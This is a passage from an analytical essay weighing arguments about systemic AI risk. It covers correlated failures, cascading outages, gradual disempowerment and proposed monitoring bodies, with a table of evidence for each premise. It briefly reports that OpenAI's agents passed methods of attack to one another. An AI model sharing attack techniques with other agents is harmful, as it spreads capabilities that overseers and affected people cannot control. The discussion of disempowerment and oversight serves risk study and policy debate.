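Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an August 2026 essay, included in their essay list *At a glance*, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Their evidence comes from two case studies and they call it early, so newer models may already have made it out of date.

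Critics dispute whether the past is a good guide to AI's future. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits on progress. *AI is not normal technology* makes the narrower point that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. This point is logically correct. Slow adoption so far is evidence about the next few years, but it can't rule out a later acceleration.

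Average adoption may also be the wrong measure. The CrowdStrike outage hit only a small share of computers, and it was so costly because of which ones it hit. An economy that uses AI for only a few per cent of its working hours could still be fragile if those hours included fraud checks at most banks and those banks all relied on the same few suppliers. Some adoption is also fast, with ChatGPT gaining about 300 million weekly users in roughly six months of 2025.

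### How much evidence each premise has

| Premise | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| AI is taking over functions that societies depend on | Employers, banks and government agencies already use it for important decisions | That people will become unable to do this work themselves |
| Its failures are correlated | Several of the cases, and tests in which different models made the same mistakes | How strong the correlation is in power, health care and other vital services |
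| Failures spread between sectors | One software update hit airlines, hospitals and banks | That a failure of AI in one sector would set off failures in the next |
| Each failure weakens recovery | Insurers are starting to exclude AI, which leaves businesses less able to absorb losses | That such effects outweigh what organisations learn from failures |
| Damage builds up until it is irreversible | None from the cases | All of it |

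The evidence for the third premise is weaker than it first appears. The airlines and hospitals failed together because they ran the same software, not because trouble at the airlines spread to the hospitals. There are better examples of failures spreading within one field. Trouble in the futures market spread to individual shares in 2010, and OpenAI's agents passed methods of attack to one another. But Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on failures spreading across fields, from power to finance to politics.

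The cases are mostly evidence against the fourth premise. American market regulators, CrowdStrike, PHP's developers and OpenAI all strengthened their defences after a failure.

That pattern could change if failures came so quickly that organisations had no time to learn from them, or if nobody noticed them. Hidden damage, such as the harm to wrongly rejected job applicants, therefore seems more likely to accumulate than damage from a series of conspicuous outages. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which early signs would show that a society was near the point of no return.

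The two sides agree on some policies despite their different forecasts. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour early warning systems and better reporting of failures. They disagree with Kasirzadeh about the most advanced models, for which she wants central, international oversight.

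None of this would necessarily detect gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest looking for it by tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of workers and capital, and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. If those figures stayed low for decades while AI became far more capable, their argument would look much weaker.
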